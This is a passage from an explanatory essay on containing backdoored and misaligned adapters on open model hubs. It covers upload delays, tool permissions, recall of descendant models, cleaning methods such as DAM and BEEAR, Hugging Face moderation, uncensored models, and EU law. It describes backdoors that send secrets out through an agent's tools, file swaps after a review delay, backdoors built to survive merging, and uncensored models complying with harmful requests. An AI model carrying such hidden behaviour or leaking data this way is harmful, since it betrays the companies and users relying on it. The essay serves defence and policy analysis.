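of harmful files before promotion. For a crude malicious program with T = 3, a one-week delay catches 90%. For a backdoor in the weights that takes 1,000 days to notice, it catches 0.7%. The delay also makes T somewhat longer, because fewer people see the file.

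Even a two-day delay would have kept the fake Privacy Filter off the list while it collected likes. The delay would have to restart whenever an author replaced a file. Otherwise, an attacker could upload a harmless version first and swap in a malicious one after the delay ended.

### Limits on the deployed model

For an agent, the surrounding software adds another factor to the earlier estimate of harmful events, N · m · q · s:

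N · m · q · s · a

where a is the share of attempted harmful actions that the software allows. The company that runs the agent doesn't know how often the trigger appears (q) or how reliably the backdoor works (s), but it controls a. If the email tool accepts only addresses inside the company, an adapter that tries to mail secrets to an outsider fails every time, whatever its trigger is.

Permissions are the most dependable defense against backdoors that act through tools, but they offer no protection when the harm is in the answer itself, such as insecure code or bad medical advice.

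Red Hat's sample network policy restricts which programs can contact the model server. That would stop an intruder from loading an adapter into it, but the policy doesn't cover outgoing traffic, so a poisoned agent's tools could still send data out. A company would need a second rule to prevent that.

Red Hat also recommends testing adapters with more than accuracy benchmarks. It suggests tests such as prompts that should not lead to tool use, prompts with content that looks confidential, and canaries, which are invented secrets that reveal a leak if they turn up elsewhere. These tests would probably catch the adapter in Red Hat's own demonstration, because its trigger was a topic that a drug company would think to try, but they would probably miss an adapter triggered by a rare phrase.

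### Takedown and recall

Deleting a carrier early also reduces the number of carriers in later generations, but it doesn't help people who already have the file. Anyone can download most public models without an account, so the hub's operators often don't know whom to warn.

Gated repositories require users to log in and accept conditions before they get the files, which creates a list of people to contact. But gating can have legal consequences in the EU, where some open models are exempt from certain duties. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, collecting personal data in return for access counts as monetization and ends the exemption, unless the data are used only for security. An author who collects addresses solely to warn people should therefore still be exempt, but may not be if they also send advertising.

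Deletion can make it harder to learn about a problem, since a user who returns to the page finds nothing there. A hub could instead remove the files but keep the page, with a warning and the digest of the withdrawn version. Downloaders could then check their own copies, and other hubs could search for the same digest. Cornelißen identified the copy on Ollama this way. However, a digest matches only exact copies, so these checks would miss merged or quantized versions.

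Recalling a carrier's descendants is harder. Suppose uploaders record a share ρ of the links between models and their parents. One missing link breaks the chain, so these records connect a carrier to a descendant k generations later with probability ρᵏ. If ρ is 0.8, the recall reaches 80% of children, 64% of grandchildren and 51% of great-grandchildren. Comparing weights can identify some missing links, but not for every merged or compressed copy.

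A hub should test a carrier's descendants before deleting them. Plain backdoors often vanish in merges, so many descendants may be harmless, and their authors did nothing wrong. Once someone has identified the trigger, testing each descendant takes minutes. A misaligned disposition has no trigger to try, so each test would take hundreds of answers or more. Until the tests are done, the hub could label the descendants as under review and keep them off its recommendation lists.

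Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains how to report a repository but describes no procedure for warning people who have already downloaded it or built on it. Companies that merged an adapter with a hidden behavior into a private product would have to learn of the problem from the news or a security bulletin.

### Removing the behavior from a model

A user who has loaded a suspicious adapter without merging it can detach it and get the base model back unchanged. After a merge, anyone who has the adapter file and knows its weight w in the merge can subtract w · (α/r) · BA from each affected matrix. This removes everything the adapter added, including its useful skill. The subtraction does not undo changes made by any later training or quantization.

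Cleaning methods are for people who don't know which part of a model is harmful, or who want to keep the skill. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) introduced an early one for merges, Defense-Aware Merging (DAM), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*. They merged six versions of the image model CLIP, two of which had a backdoor. With the best existing merging method, the trigger still worked more than 70% of the time on those two models' tasks, and more than 35% of the time on average across all six. Established backdoors worked much less often in Zhang and colleagues' merges, which each included only one backdoored model and used other kinds of backdoor.

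The trigger also began to work on tasks from the clean models, such as reading house numbers. Yang and colleagues think this happens because the models share some weights that are used for every task, and a backdoor in those weights affects all the tasks.

DAM assumes that the person merging doesn't know the trigger or which models are carriers. It alternates between two steps:

1. For each task, it searches for one small change to the input pictures that disturbs the merged model as a trigger would. This artificial pattern stands in for the real trigger.
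2. It looks for weights that are especially sensitive to the pattern, and for weights where the tasks interfere with each other, and resets both groups to the base model's values.

If θ₀ is the base model and τᵢ is the difference between model i and the base, the result is

θ = θ₀ + Σᵢ λᵢ · (m₁ ⊙ m₂ ⊙ τᵢ)

where λᵢ is model i's weight in the merge and ⊙ means multiplying number by number. The masks m₁ and m₂ have one entry for each weight of the model, and an entry of zero cancels the change to that weight. The first mask deals with interference between tasks and the second with the suspected backdoor. Since some weights serve both the backdoor and the skill, the second mask costs some accuracy.

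The method needs sample images for every task but no labels. Compared with earlier merging methods, it lowered the attack success rate by 2 to 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 1%. This gain is modest, since even a 10-point drop from a 70% success rate, for example, would leave the backdoor working 60% of the time.

The linear example used earlier for merging suggests why partial cleaning can achieve so little. A backdoor of strength 6 competes with a preference of 2 for the normal answer. If cleaning removes a share ρ of the backdoor's strength, the balance in favor of the attacker's answer is

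6(1 − ρ) − 2

Removing half of the backdoor's strength leaves a balance of +1, so it still works every time. The backdoor stops working only when the fraction removed, ρ, exceeds two-thirds, or five-sixths if the attacker has doubled the strength from 6 to 12.

DAM's experiments were on image classifiers, and its first step doesn't carry over directly to language models because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. In *BEEAR* (2024), Yi Zeng and colleagues searched for a shift in a language model's internal states that made it misbehave, then trained the model to behave well despite that shift. This cut the success rate of backdoors planted during safety training from over 95% to under 1%, and that of a backdoor that produced insecure code from 47% to zero. The models remained about as useful as before. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger but does have to specify the bad behavior,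 so the method could miss a backdoor that does something the defender didn't anticipate.

Merging can itself weaken backdoors. Ansh Arora and colleagues (2024) merged backdoored language models with other fine-tunes of the same base model, and the attack success rate fell by about 75% on average. *Merge Hijacking* and similar attacks have since shown how to build backdoors that survive merging. *LoRA-Patch* repairs adapters without needing to know the trigger, and it is fast enough that a hub or a company could in principle run it on every upload.

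Routine cleaning would still reduce adapters' performance. The coding and mathematics adapters of 2024 beat their base model by only about two percentage points, so a cleaning method that lowers scores by one point could erase half of that gain.

It is also hard to confirm that a repair worked. Researchers test a cleaned model by giving it the trigger they planted and counting how often it still works. A company that doesn't know the trigger can't run this test, so it can't tell whether the backdoor is gone. Discarding a suspicious adapter is therefore safer than repairing it, unless the skill it adds is hard to replace.

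### What Hugging Face scans and removes

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository for malware each time the author changes the repository. If a scanner marks a file as unsafe, the page shows a warning and the company advises the owner to remove the file, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. The procedure described there doesn't block downloads, which is consistent with the May case, in which a flagged repository with adapter-like files stayed available. The hub also uses scans by Protect AI and JFrog and, since October 2025, VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files for known malware and has been adding tools for model formats.

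The company's content policy bans malicious code and content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorized access to them, according to the clause quoted in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* on ConductAtlas, an archive of website terms. A data-stealing adapter would probably break these rules. An adapter that quietly smears a politician might not, because it attacks no computer and the clause doesn't mention undisclosed behavior.

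Hugging Face can remove content or suspend accounts, and users can appeal to the company or to an outside dispute body, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. When someone reports a repository through the ordinary menu, a public discussion opens on its page. The discussion warns other visitors, but it also alerts the uploader, who can then move the files elsewhere before a moderator looks at the report.

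Moderators sometimes offer to restore blocked content if the owner fixes it. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member, no-mad, blocked public access to a Space after a private report about its picture gallery. The owner could still edit the Space, and no-mad offered to restore public access once the owner had removed the pictures or added safeguards. That is reasonable for a careless owner and would suit an accidentally misaligned adapter, which its author could retrain. If an adapter contained a deliberate backdoor, an offer to reinstate it would mainly help the attacker.

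Moderation also leaves in place a lot of material that anyone can discover with a single prompt. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that a European watchdog tested nine top image tools on the hub and found that seven would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. The watchdog also found that only 3% of tools had any moderation. A moderation system that misses such easily discovered behavior is unlikely to find a backdoor unless an outsider reports one.

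### The dispute over uncensored models

Critics have pressed Hugging Face hardest over models whose safeguards were openly removed. In early October 2026, the company took down a version of GLM-5.3, a strong open model, whose name indicated it was for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same creator still had another uncensored GLM-5.3 on the hub and that other accounts were advertising similar models. One account claimed its model had written working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only the first model.

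The policy bans models designed for attacks, but removing a model's refusals doesn't show what someone designed it for. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the collection attracts criminals and that mass distribution is worse than each criminal removing the safeguards alone. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular tool for removing safeguards, replied that the result is only a machine that answers questions. But Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 exploited known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that a version without safeguards complied with every harmful request in a separate test.

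The dispute matters for hidden behavior mainly because attackers hide among these models, as the two November campaigns did. Banning all of them would remove that cover, but also thousands of files whose authors were honest about their changes. A narrower rule would require authors to disclose any change in behavior they know of. A hidden backdoor would then break the rules whatever it did, while an accurately described uncensored model would not. The hub would still have to find violations, but it would not have to argue about whether the behavior was harmful enough.

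### Nvidia's planned purchase

On 3 September 2026 the chip company Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that the hub would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's hardware. He added that the company's engineers could help improve safety and model evaluation.

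Nvidia doesn't yet own Hugging Face, and the deal was still waiting for regulators on 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected completion date. In late October, the US Justice Department was examining whether the deal would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report summarized by Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

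The purchase could provide resources for containment. By the earlier estimate, running a million adapters on a list of likely triggers would take about a week on a hundred graphics cards, a trivial number for Nvidia. But Huang describes Nvidia as the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub. As Nvidia's subsidiary, the hub would have to judge uploads from both its owner and its owner's competitors. This conflict of interest is a good reason to let outsiders run the tests and publish the results.

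### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, such as documenting the model and respecting copyright. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Someone who modifies such a model could in principle become a provider too.

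The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) set a high threshold for treating someone who modifies a model as a provider. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

An adapter maker will almost never reach that. Training a model with N weights on D tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 6ND operations. Training a LoRA adapter on D′ tokens takes about 4ND′, because it skips most of the work of calculating changes to the frozen weights. The adapter passes the threshold when

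4ND′ > ⅓ · 6ND, or D′ > D/2

The author would need half as many tokens as the laboratory used to train the base model, whatever the model's size. Alibaba trained its earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so an adapter for one of these models would need about 18 trillion. That is 180,000 times as many as 100 million tokens, which would be a generous amount for a hobbyist.

For modifiers who can't find out how much compute was used to train the original model, the guidelines set a fallback threshold, which for most models is one-third of 10²³ operations. An adapter for a base model with 27 billion weights would reach this after training on about 310 billion tokens. That would take over two and a half years on one data-center graphics card sustaining 400 trillion operations per second, or about ten days on a hundred such cards. A company could cross the threshold, but only with a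 training run far larger than any backdoor needs. Even then, it would only have to document the modification.

The compute threshold is a reasonable way to spare small developers paperwork, but compute is a poor measure of this danger because the backdoors in the laboratory studies took very little training. Lowering the threshold far enough to cover such backdoors would make almost everyone who shares an adapter a regulated provider, and attackers would ignore the rules anyway.

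The Commission's enforcement powers therefore matter mostly for base models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their availability and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

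### Who is responsible

Someone who plants a backdoor to steal data may be committing a computer crime, but prosecutors would first have to identify the author, who may be anonymous. An author who publishes a misaligned adapter by accident probably hasn't broken the law. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, as long as it acts promptly once it finds out. A hub therefore has a legal reason to respond to reports, but much less legal reason to search for illegal content itself.

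A company that puts the model into a product may be liable for harm the model causes. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If a company builds free open-source software into something it sells and a defect in that software injures a customer, the customer can claim against the company, but not against a volunteer who published the software non-commercially.

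Holding the company liable for the finished product makes some sense, because the company chose the adapter and decides what the product may do. But a small firm can't scan a hub or trace the descendants of an adapter that carries a hidden behavior. Only the hub can warn everyone who visits an adapter's page, and only the author knows what was in the training data. The company's liability gives neither of them much reason to share what they know, so hub rules on disclosure and lineage would have to fill that gap.

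### The case for open hubs

Hugging Face accepts some responsibility for what it hosts. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* acknowledges that a host can amplify harm, and says the company weighs the tensions case by case, in discussion with its users. Supporters of open models fear that stricter general rules would do more harm than good. Nvidia's Huang argues that open models let universities, small businesses and public institutions use advanced AI without training it from scratch, and says more than 200,000 companies are on the hub. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the hardware that many of them use, but the number of users suggests that the benefit is real.

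Defenders also argue that anyone can inspect a public file. The record supports them on malicious code and templates. Düzgün could not have found the November template attacks if the models had been available only through private services. The survey by Yoshida and colleagues and the studies of model families also depended on published adapters. A customer of a closed service can't examine its weights for a backdoor.

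The argument that openness helps defenders is weaker so far for behavior in the weights. Openness makes it possible to scan a whole hub's weights, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will pay to do so. It also gives attackers free access to popular adapters that they could merge a backdoor into. On balance, openness still helps defenders more, because they need access to every adapter, while an attacker needs only one good one, which would be easy to get anyway.

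The other main argument is that restrictions push sharing to places where fewer people are watching. For example, in May 2025 the image-model site Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, announced a ban on models that imitate real people, many of which had been used to make nonconsensual pornography. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organized on Discord to save the files and upload them again elsewhere. The ban reduced what Civitai hosted, but thousands of the models remained available.

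This shows that bans displace files that people want, but not that bans make sharing less visible, because the files moved to Hugging Face, the largest public hub, where journalists could count them. If Hugging Face had banned them too, they might have moved to a private chat server or a file-sharing network with no scanner, public reports or download counts.

Displacement is a serious objection to banning uncensored models, because their users know what they are getting and would follow the models to another site. It is a much weaker objection to refusing pickle files or removing an adapter with a confirmed backdoor, since hardly anyone wants an adapter for its backdoor and most users could switch to a clean alternative. Civitai also gave uploaders notice before it removed their models, which gave the archivists time to copy them, but a hub has no reason to give notice before removing a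 confirmed backdoor.
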